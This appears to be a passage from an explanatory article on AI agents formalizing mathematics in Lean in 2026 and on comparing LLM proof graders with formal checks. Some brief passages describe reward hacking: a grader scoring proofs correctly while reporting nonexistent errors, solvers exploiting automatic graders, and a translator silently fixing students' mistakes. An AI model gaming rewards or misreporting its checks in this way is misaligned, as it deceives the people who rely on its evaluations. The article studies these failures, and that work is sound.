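
| Date | Project | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Prime number theorem, by the company Math Inc. | Finished, but people had to step in whenever the AI got stuck |
| January 2026 | A topology textbook, by Josef Urban | 130,000 lines in two weeks, covering large parts of the book |
| March 2026 | Densest sphere packing in 24 dimensions, by Math Inc. | About 500,000 lines, later cut to 200,000 |
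| May 2026 | 26 textbooks, by Meta | A large part of the material |
| September 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem, by Anthropic | 13 million lines in 11 days |
| September 2026 | Blowup of the Navier–Stokes equations, by OpenAI | A Lean proof released with the announcement |

Math Inc. announced the 24-dimensional proof about a week after finishing the eight-dimensional case. The first version was about as long as the Kepler proof. The textbook results are less reliable, since Lean users found serious errors in the parts of Meta's translation that they examined.

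Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, remarked that by September people no longer needed to write Lean code themselves because AI could generate it.

### How agents formalize a paper

An agent starts with a plan of lemmas, much like the proof sketches in earlier pipelines, and then works on the lemmas separately. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where many agents can work on the same plan.

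One of their projects was Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the sensitivity conjecture. It concerns a cube in n dimensions, which has 2ⁿ corners. If someone chooses more than half of the corners, at least one chosen corner must have √n or more chosen neighbours. The plan has three main lemmas about eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain vectors:

1. A certain matrix with one row and one column per corner has 2ⁿ eigenvalues. Half of them are √n and half are −√n.
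2. If someone deletes k rows and the matching columns from such a matrix, the largest remaining eigenvalue is at least as big as the original matrix's (k + 1)th largest.
3. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix for the chosen corners is no bigger than the largest number of chosen neighbours that any chosen corner has.

Keeping more than half of the corners means deleting at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 rows. The largest eigenvalue of the remaining matrix is therefore at least the 2ⁿ⁻¹th largest eigenvalue of the original, which is √n. By the third lemma, some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours.

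On Prove2Me, an agent can write this final argument in Lean before anyone has proved the lemmas. Each unproved lemma becomes a separate task. The agent working on a lemma searches for existing theorems it can use, writes a proof, compiles it and repairs the errors. If the lemma is too hard, the agent can split it into smaller ones. If the lemma is false, an agent can prove its negation. In the sensitivity project, for example, one agent relied on a lemma that another agent disproved. The first agent added a missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma completed that part of the proof.

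Keeping statements and proofs separate also saves time. In an ordinary Lean project, changing one proof forces Lean to recompile every file that depends on it. On Prove2Me, an agent can work on a lemma without compiling the main theorem.

A person has to read and confirm the main theorem, its definitions and a few important lemmas. To help, an agent translates each of these formal statements back into ordinary mathematical language. Nobody has to read the thousands of smaller lemmas, because a badly chosen one may be useless but can't make a false theorem provable.

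### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long and relies on much other published work.

Claude's first attempts to formalize it failed. Anthropic reports that the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, where dozens of agents shared one plan. The final proof uses about 29,500 theorems, and the agents generated about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem.

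Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a project in which people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally told the AI agents what to work on next. Agents usually checked that a lemma was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after reasoning about a particular case. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample.

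Some repairs had more to do with Lean than with mathematics. Claude traced one set of "Ambiguous term" errors to the name `Gamma`, which Mathlib uses both for a function and for a family of matrix groups.

After Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, the team still had to check for circular reasoning. The platform compiles each proof separately and assumes the lemmas it imports, so if the proof of lemma A used lemma B and the proof of B used A, both would compile even though neither lemma had really been proved. The team therefore recompiled everything as a single Lean project, which rules out such circles. Comparator then replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel, and nanoda accepted it too.

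Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize the theorem, also tried to compile the code. He writes on Xena that his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He succeeded after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. A full build on a machine of that size takes 5 hours 52 minutes.

The proof is hard to reuse. According to Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), it follows Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's 1995 account of Wiles's argument rather than the modern route that Buzzard is formalizing. It proves several famous theorems only in the special cases that Fermat's theorem needs, so other mathematicians can't cite it for the general versions. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and the published code has no comments.

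The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true. But the project shows that agents can formalize a proof that depends on many areas of advanced mathematics, including some that Mathlib didn't cover.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

OpenAI's October release tested something different because its results were new. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) reports that the release contained 722 papers that claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

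Buzzard writes that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but he also counts 290 theorems with code, which is closer to 40%. The 290 include the 38 or so mentioned earlier, whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI has retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. Lean would have rejected any step that depended on the wrong sign. But three retractions are weak evidence about the other papers, because nobody has examined them all. In November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet systematically tested the Lean code either, although he had no reason to expect it to fail.

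DeMillo and Lipton object to the whole approach, arguing that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only after people have read, criticized and reused its proof, and that large numbers of unreadable papers use up the attention this requires. This is a good objection to treating a formal proof as a substitute for understanding, but it isn't evidence that the theorems are false. Benjamin Friedman, who wrote the *Proofs and Prompts* post, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this belief an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof himself.

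Even experts can find the code hard to read. One of the OpenAI papers concerns the Partition Principle, a problem in set theory that Asaf Karagila is known for promoting. In *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics*, Karagila (2026) describes the paper as unclear and muddled after a brief look. He didn't look at the Lean code because it was enormous and he knew little about using Lean. An expert like him would have to be able to read the formal statement to use his knowledge of the problem to judge whether it is right.

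### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

Lean has also checked new proofs for two of the most famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under an outside force, and Hales lists this result among this year's completed formalizations. Bastounis and colleagues dispute only whether the written proof matches the Lean proof. Several kernels also accepted Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as described earlier.

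These checks were more useful than the one for Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had accepted for three decades. Understanding a new proof of this difficulty can take experts months or years. With a Lean proof, they can first establish that the theorem is true and then study the argument.

### Four questions to ask about a Lean proof

Buzzard proposes four questions for anyone who reads that a result "was checked in Lean". Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, published on a website written by a language model, applies them to the 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. The table compares the answers with those for the Fermat proof:

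| Question | How to test it | Fermat proof | The website's 26 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the written one? | Read the statement and its definitions | Yes, and the proof also yields Mathlib's version | 13 claims on the site went further than the files |
| Does the code compile? | Build it | Yes, on a very large machine | 24 did under the newest Lean |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Print the axiom report; use Comparator for AI-written code | Yes, from the three standard axioms | Yes, but 8 theorems used an axiom that the site had said they avoided |
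| Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? | Run other kernels | nanoda found no problem | Six kernels accepted all 26 after repairs |

Most of the website's problems concerned the first question, which software can't settle. The agents that compared the pages with the files left another 20 possible mismatches for later review. These agents were language models too, so they may have missed some.

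The unexpected axiom was `Classical.choice`, one of Lean's three standard axioms, so the eight theorems were still valid. It appeared because a new release of Lean changed how the system finds a routine fact about natural numbers. The two files that didn't compile had also worked under older releases. An author who publishes a Lean proof should therefore state which version of Lean it needs.

Anyone repeating these tests should print the axiom report for the theorem itself. The `lake check` command also lists axioms, but its list covers everything it exports, including Lean's own basic library, so it lists `Classical.choice` even for a project whose only theorem uses no axioms.

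### When the statement needs thousands of lines

The length of a proof doesn't determine how hard its statement is to check. Fermat's Last Theorem has a 13-million-line proof and a one-line statement about whole numbers. The Hodge conjecture in geometry is still unproved, but one Lean version of its statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, because Mathlib doesn't yet contain some of the basic objects it needs.

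The written proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up 10,000 to 15,000 pages by more than 100 authors, according to Scientific American. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. Under the classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

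In autumn 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of a theorem that takes five lines to state. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from a library called Tau Ceti. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on, including those of all the sporadic groups. According to the library's project page, AIs write and review the code, while people decide what it should cover. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

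He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of a sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real one would be missing from the list, so the classification would be false and Lean couldn't prove it. But this argument works only for mistakes that make the statement false. A definition that covered too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, and nobody would notice the mistake from the proof.

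An independent version could help. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gives a human-written statement of the classification for an older version of Lean, with definitions of the sporadic groups. Proving that the two complete statements are equivalent would reveal nothing if both are provable. A useful comparison would prove, for each group, that both libraries define the same one.

### What a mathematician needs to know

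Most papers are much easier to formalize than these famous theorems. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (November 2026), Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor give a basic set of prompts for coding agents. They write that agents can use these prompts to formalize any paper under 150 pages that is self-contained apart from what is in Mathlib. In February and March, they still needed special workflows and tools, which they now consider largely unnecessary.

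The mathematician's main job is to check the statement. This requires reading Lean, which is much easier than writing it. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, estimates that about 10 hours of classes taught him enough to check that his papers' theorems were stated correctly in Lean. To practise, his group asked a language model for two Lean versions of a theorem, one with a subtle mistake, and tried to find the mistake.

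Taylor and a collaborator formalized two of their papers within a month, and more than a dozen people in their research community have since verified their own papers. These reports come from enthusiasts, and neither text includes the number of failed attempts, but they show that someone without much programming experience can learn to use the method.

Formalization can also help before a paper is finished. Taylor describes papers on differential equations that run to more than 100 pages and divide into five or six largely separate parts. Verifying one part lets the researchers rely on it and take more risks with the others.

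### What it costs

A subscription to a leading AI service may be enough. Chen and colleagues give these figures for projects that agents completed on Prove2Me in June and July 2026, along with an earlier project that used a large, centrally controlled group of agents:

| Project | Lines of Lean | Agents | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on matrix completion | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600 |
| Theorem in complexity theory | 55,000 | 3 | 8 | $400 |
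| Textbook on bandit algorithms | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400 |
| Textbook on linear optimization | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200 |
| Earlier project: combinatorics textbook | 130,000 | 30,000 | 7 | $100,000 |

Prove2Me probably wasn't 250 times cheaper. Its costs are the price of one month's subscription, about $200 per person, while the $100,000 is an estimate of token costs at metered prices. A subscription can cost much less than the computing behind it. The Prove2Me projects also used newer models and formalized different material. None of the figures includes the time people spent checking statements.

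The Fermat proof was far more expensive. At an assumed price of $25 per million output tokens, its six billion output tokens would cost $150,000, excluding the cost of the text the agents read.

### Where the library runs out

How hard a paper is to formalize depends more on the results it uses without proof than on its length. A 20-page paper that cites three deep theorems may be harder to formalize than a 140-page paper that proves everything from material in Mathlib. If Mathlib lacks a theorem that the paper cites, the agent has to formalize that theorem too or assume it without proof.

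According to Taylor, Mathlib covers most undergraduate mathematics, much of what graduate students learn and some research topics. The large projects needed material it lacked. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude had to build much of the theory of modular curves and other objects that connect geometry with number theory. The Hodge conjecture needed basic tools from algebraic geometry, and the classification of finite simple groups needed most of the sporadic groups.

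Researchers can fill some gaps themselves. Muñoz-Lahoz created a library for Banach lattices, a topic in analysis, and had its core theory in place within two months with help from AI. But a library that other people will use needs general theorems and readable code, and agents asked only for a valid proof often produce neither.

### Why the largest projects are hard to re-check

Running several kernels on a proof is easy for a small project and much harder for the largest ones. de Moura gives the sizes of some current projects:

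| Project | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| Mathlib | 2.5 million |
| Tau Ceti | More than 3 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | More than 13 million |
| General Courtade–Kumar theorem | More than 50 million |
| Proposed libraries | More than 1 billion |

He writes that the current way of running external kernels doesn't scale to projects this large, and that it lacks incremental checking and a binary export format, which would be more compact than today's text files. An external kernel now starts from the beginning each time, so changing a single lemma means exporting and checking the entire project again.

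The kernel's speed may not be the main obstacle. con-leche checks all of Mathlib in 100 seconds. At that rate, it would need about 9 minutes for the Fermat proof, 33 minutes for 50 million lines and 11 hours for a billion. These estimates are optimistic because machine-written proofs can take much more computation to check than Mathlib's. About 11,700 files in the Fermat project set their own limits on computation, some of them 2,000 times Lean's default. The team also had to modify nanoda to make it faster, but didn't change its logical rules.

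Before an external kernel can check a proof, someone has to build and export the project. For the Fermat proof, the build alone takes more than 560 core-hours and more memory than most mathematicians' computers have. These mathematicians can read the statement themselves, but they have to rely on someone else's report that the proof compiles.

Prove2Me's design suggests one way to make checking incremental. A program could check each theorem separately against the statements of the lemmas it uses, then confirm that the lemmas don't depend on each other circularly. After a change, it would need to re-check only the affected theorems. But users would also have to trust the program that matches each lemma's statement with its proof. The Fermat team rebuilt the whole proof as one project so that it wouldn't have to rely on this kind of bookkeeping alone.

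Large proofs also need maintenance. When Anthropic moved the Fermat proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 19% of its proof files needed individual repairs.

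## Is a symbolic check more reliable than a model that grades the solution?

A Lean proof of a faithful statement is much stronger evidence than a grading model's approval. But a grading model can assess many solutions for which a proof assistant gives no result, so the better choice depends on the purpose of the check.

### The case for a grader

A grading model works on the solution as written, so it needs no translation. It works in any field and can describe what is wrong with the argument. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a solution to an olympiad problem that proves a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all non-zero members of S have the same sign. The paper's grader detected the unjustified step and explained it.

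Lean's feedback is often less helpful. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tested a Lean-based checker with students in a linear algebra course. Experts judged that only 61 of 97 error messages about single steps explained the mistake as a human collaborator would. Most of the others concerned details below the level at which the student was writing.

Model graders are also cheap. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) reports grading costs of $0.0016 per olympiad proof with the open model GPT-OSS-120B and $0.16 with Claude Opus 4.7.

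The advantage in coverage is shrinking now that coding agents can formalize many research papers.

### How to build a grader

The simplest grader is a general-purpose model with a marking prompt. DeepSeek instead trained one, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and had experts score a sample: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. If the expert's score is s and the grader's is s′, the grader earns

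1 − |s′ − s|

A grader can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while reporting an error that isn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported errors exist and justify the score, and multiplied the reward by the second model's rating. The average rating of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

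The grader then supplied the reward for training a proof generator. As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so the grader needed new training data. The team ran the grader many times on each new proof and used the second model to confirm any reported errors. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

For the hardest problems, the system revised its proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed 64 separate gradings. Experts marked the best proofs and judged that they completely solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition, the proofs earned 118 of 120 points. The grader was good enough to guide a search, but these results don't measure how often it accepts a wrong proof.

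### How often graders are wrong

Measuring that requires proofs that people have already marked. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, released 1,000 of them as IMO-GradingBench, each with a mark from 0 to 7. Grayzel ran three cheap graders on all 1,000, counting 6 or 7 as a pass. The error rates below follow from the reported precision and recall:

| Grader | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
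|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 28% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10% | 19% |
| At least two of the three accept | 16% | 9% |
| All three accept | 7% | 22% |

Requiring all three to agree, rather than a majority, cuts false acceptances by more than half but more than doubles false rejections. Even then, about one accepted proof in seven is wrong. More expensive graders didn't clearly do better. On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 matched the human pass or fail decision for 85.5%, and GPT-OSS-120B for 87.5%.

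These graders had a correct solution to compare with, which nobody has for an open problem. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested graders with and without a reference solution and a marking scheme. They planted errors in correct solutions to six olympiad problems, producing 48 solutions, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two human experts reached 0.76. The best model stayed below 0.70 with both aids and reached 0.53 without them.

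A grader's error rate depends heavily on the proofs it grades. In a test described below, GPT-5.4 accepted about 4% of the wrong olympiad proofs written by a 2024 model. The invalid proofs in AdvancedMathBench were unusually deceptive, and leading graders accepted a far larger share of them.

Errors in research papers are even harder for models to find. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected. GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of these errors in all eight readings. The team's method rewrites a proof as small self-contained blocks, still in ordinary language, and grades each block separately. On 16 research-level proofs with referee reports, GPT-5.5 used this method to find 66% of the errors the referees had identified in one run, compared with 54% when it graded each proof as a whole.

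Some graders also treat whatever the problem asks for as true. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes solvers that "proved" a false statement by wrongly claiming that the polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, in which a single element generates each ideal. No single polynomial generates the ideal generated by x and y. Nearly every leading grader still gave the proof at least 0.9 out of 1. Graders also took marks off when other solvers correctly gave a counterexample to a false claim. A sound kernel can't accept a proof of a false statement if the statement is formalized faithfully, because no such proof exists.

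Repeated grading helps only if the grader sometimes detects the error. A grader with an independent 50% chance of detecting it each time would almost always do so within ten readings, but one that misinterprets a step may miss the error every time. In *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a small model judged 200 reasoning problems 241 times each. It gave the same verdict every time on 90 of them, and taking the majority of all 241 verdicts was no more accurate than using one.

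A grader can also leave many answers unresolved, as Lean does. *Theoria* (2026) describes a checker of informal reasoning that certified 105 of 185 answers to very hard expert-written questions. Of those 105, 96 strictly matched the reference answer, so the checker still made some false acceptances.

### Both kinds of check on the same solutions

FaithSieve adds Lean to a grader. It splits a proof into small steps, and a model picks out the suspicious ones. Another model translates these into Lean, and a third component tries to prove the claim or its negation. SymPy handles purely numerical claims. A language model then weighs all the evidence and gives the verdict. Wang and colleagues compared this system with GPT-5.4 reading the proof by itself, on 550 proofs that experts had labelled:

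| Proofs | Method | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | GPT-5.4 alone | 8 of 197 (4.1%) | 33 of 153 (21.6%) |
| Olympiad | FaithSieve | 8 of 197 (4.1%) | 14 of 153 (9.2%) |
| University | GPT-5.4 alone | 4 of 70 (5.7%) | 22 of 130 (16.9%) |
| University | FaithSieve | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 9 of 130 (6.9%) |

Here, Lean's whole benefit came from fewer false rejections, not fewer false acceptances. This is likely because a formal proof can clear a suspicious step, but when a step is wrong, the search for a proof usually just fails, which doesn't establish the error. Most of the errors may also have been easy for GPT-5.4 to detect, because GPT-4o wrote the proofs being graded.

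The benefit wasn't cheap. In a separate cost test, FaithSieve used 137 times as many tokens per problem as GPT-5.4 alone.

LeanSide relies more directly on Lean, though a model still translates the proofs. Of 56 fully correct student proofs, it marked 11 as wrong and 4 as incomplete, so it failed to confirm 27%. It accepted very few wrong or incomplete proofs. The test conditions favoured LeanSide, because the team had prepared a library of useful lemmas for the course's problems.

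The translator altered 2% of the correct steps and 19% of the wrong ones. If a student forgot to transpose a matrix, for example, the dimensions no longer matched and the Lean statement wouldn't compile. The translator retried until the statement compiled, which meant correcting the student's mistake. Cornish and colleagues found the same pattern with deliberately broken steps. LeanSide shows students a back-translation of each step, and in 11 revisions they discovered their own mistake by noticing that the back-translation differed from what they had written.

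In two earlier comparisons, Sazonova and colleagues' test and JURY-RL, the Lean pipeline accepted fewer wrong solutions than a judging model did but missed more right ones, as expected. The step checks in HERMES and Safe beat reward models, sometimes by very little.

No published study appears to have compared a leading 2026 grader with a strict Lean pipeline, in which the kernel's check determines the verdict, on the same hard written proofs. The two methods' error rates were mostly measured on different problems, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading.

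### A worked example with 1,000 solutions

Suppose 600 of 1,000 solutions are right and 400 are wrong. All the rates in this example are assumed, but the graders' rates are close to Grayzel's results, and the Lean pipeline's acceptance rate for right solutions is close to Sazonova and colleagues' 60.9%.

| Check | Right solutions accepted | Right solutions lost | Wrong solutions accepted | Wrong share of accepted |
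|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient grader (accepts 90% of right, 15% of wrong) | 540 | 60 | 60 | 10.0% |
| Strict grader (80% of right, 7% of wrong) | 480 | 120 | 28 | 5.5% |
| Lean pipeline (60% of right, 1% of wrong) | 360 | 240 | 4 | 1.1% |

For a **benchmark score**, the lenient grader is best. It accepts 600 solutions, which happens to be the true number because its two kinds of error cancel out. The Lean pipeline would report 36.4% instead of 60%. The errors wouldn't cancel for a weaker model with only 200 right solutions: the grader would report 30% and Lean 12.8%. If people mark a sample to measure the error rates, either score can be corrected:

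true share = (accepted share − f) / (t − f)

t is the share of right solutions that the check accepts, and f is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. For the weaker model, the grader's score of 0.30 is corrected to (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.20. The correction fails if t or f differs between models, for example because one model's errors are more convincing.

For a training reward, the 60 false acceptances matter more, because training reinforces whatever passes and may push the grader's error rate above 15%. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports that an automatic grader's marks had a 0.93 correlation with human marks but could be less accurate on AI-written proofs. It suggests treating a gap between the grader's marks and human marks as a possible sign that the solver is exploiting the grader. Lean is harder to exploit, but it leaves 240 correct solutions unconfirmed.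 A sensible compromise is to reward solutions that Lean confirms, treat the others as unresolved, and use a grader where Lean has poor coverage, with regular human checks.

Lean is the best choice for a published theorem. An author who gets an inconclusive result can keep working on the formal proof for days, so the 240 lost solutions matter much less. Right solutions are also rarer for open problems. If only 10 of 1,000 attempts were right, the lenient grader would accept 9 right ones and about 149 wrong ones, while the Lean pipeline would accept 6 right and about 10 wrong. Most of the solutions the pipeline accepted would still be wrong, but if it accepted them because of bad translations, an expert could find them by reading 16 formal statements.

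Lean's advantage depends on the translator. If bad translations let through 10% of the wrong solutions instead of 1%, the pipeline would accept 40 wrong solutions along with its 360 right ones. Wrong solutions would then make up 10% of those accepted, the same share as with the lenient grader, and the pipeline would still fail to accept 240 right solutions.

### Combining the two

A grader can screen solutions before Lean checks them. In the example, the lenient grader would send Lean 600 of the 1,000 solutions. If the grader's errors are independent of Lean's, Lean would then accept 324 right solutions and about one wrong one. Screening avoids 400 Lean checks but loses 36 right solutions that Lean would have accepted. FaithSieve screens single steps this way and sent 31.5% of them on for closer examination.

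A grader can also judge only whether the formal statement is faithful to the informal one, while Lean checks the proof. Magenta works this way, and its accepted answers were much more reliable with the grader switched on. Leang and colleagues assume that comparing two statements is easier than writing a formal one, but they still call the guarantee "soft" because it depends on a language model.

FaithSieve's tests show that such a judge helps but makes mistakes. On the olympiad proofs, the full system gave the right verdict 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.0% without any formal evidence and 86.3% with formal evidence but a disabled or loosened faithfulness check. Poorly filtered Lean results were therefore worse than none. Yet when experts reviewed 135 translated statements, they found that the faithfulness check had passed 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones and rejected 10 of the 115 faithful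 ones.

In the example with the bad translator, those rates would reduce the wrong acceptances from 40 to 26 and the right ones from 360 to about 329. The share of acceptances that were wrong would fall only from 10% to 7.3%. These figures assume that all the wrong acceptances came from unfaithful statements and that all the right solutions had faithful ones.

Lean can also correct the model that grades. *ProofPatch* (2026) overruled a model's verdict on a translation into Lean whenever Lean refuted the translated statement or found its hypotheses contradictory. This changed only seven of 1,487 verdicts, five of them for the better.

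### What benchmark scores leave out

Mathematics benchmarks score different things:

| What the benchmark scores | Examples | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | AIME, MATH-500 | Whether the argument is valid |
| Written proofs | IMO-ProofBench, IMProofBench | Errors that the graders miss |
| Formal proofs | miniF2F, PutnamBench | Translation, written explanation, and topics that the library covers badly |

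The same model can score very differently on final answers and written proofs. In 2025, Luong and colleagues tested GPT-5 on two sets of olympiad problems. It got 65.6% of the final answers right on one set, but earned 20.0% of the points for written proofs on the harder half of the other. Because the problems were different, the gap doesn't come only from bad arguments.

Scores for written proofs also depend on who or what marks them. Luong and colleagues built an automatic grader for IMO-ProofBench but based their main results on marks from human experts. "Escaping the Cognitive Well" reports mostly automatic marks, with human marks for one full run of each of two models. IMProofBench (2025), a set of research-level problems, uses human graders, whose agreement varied considerably between its eight marking categories. Researchers who publish a score should therefore state which grader produced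 it and whether that grader had a reference solution.

Formal benchmarks avoid disputes over marking, but they can contain bad statements, as the many corrections to miniF2F showed. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running simple automatic checks for suspicious code, then having a language model look for mistranslations and people review what the model flags. Formal benchmarks also usually supply the formal statement, so a model can score well without being able to translate a problem into formal language. A model that writes excellent ordinary proofs but poor Lean will score badly.

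Scores from the same competition may therefore measure different skills. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 points on the 2024 Putnam for written proofs, which could earn partial credit. On the 2025 Putnam, Claude Opus 4.6 was given the statements and had to prove them in Rocq, and an incomplete proof earned no credit.
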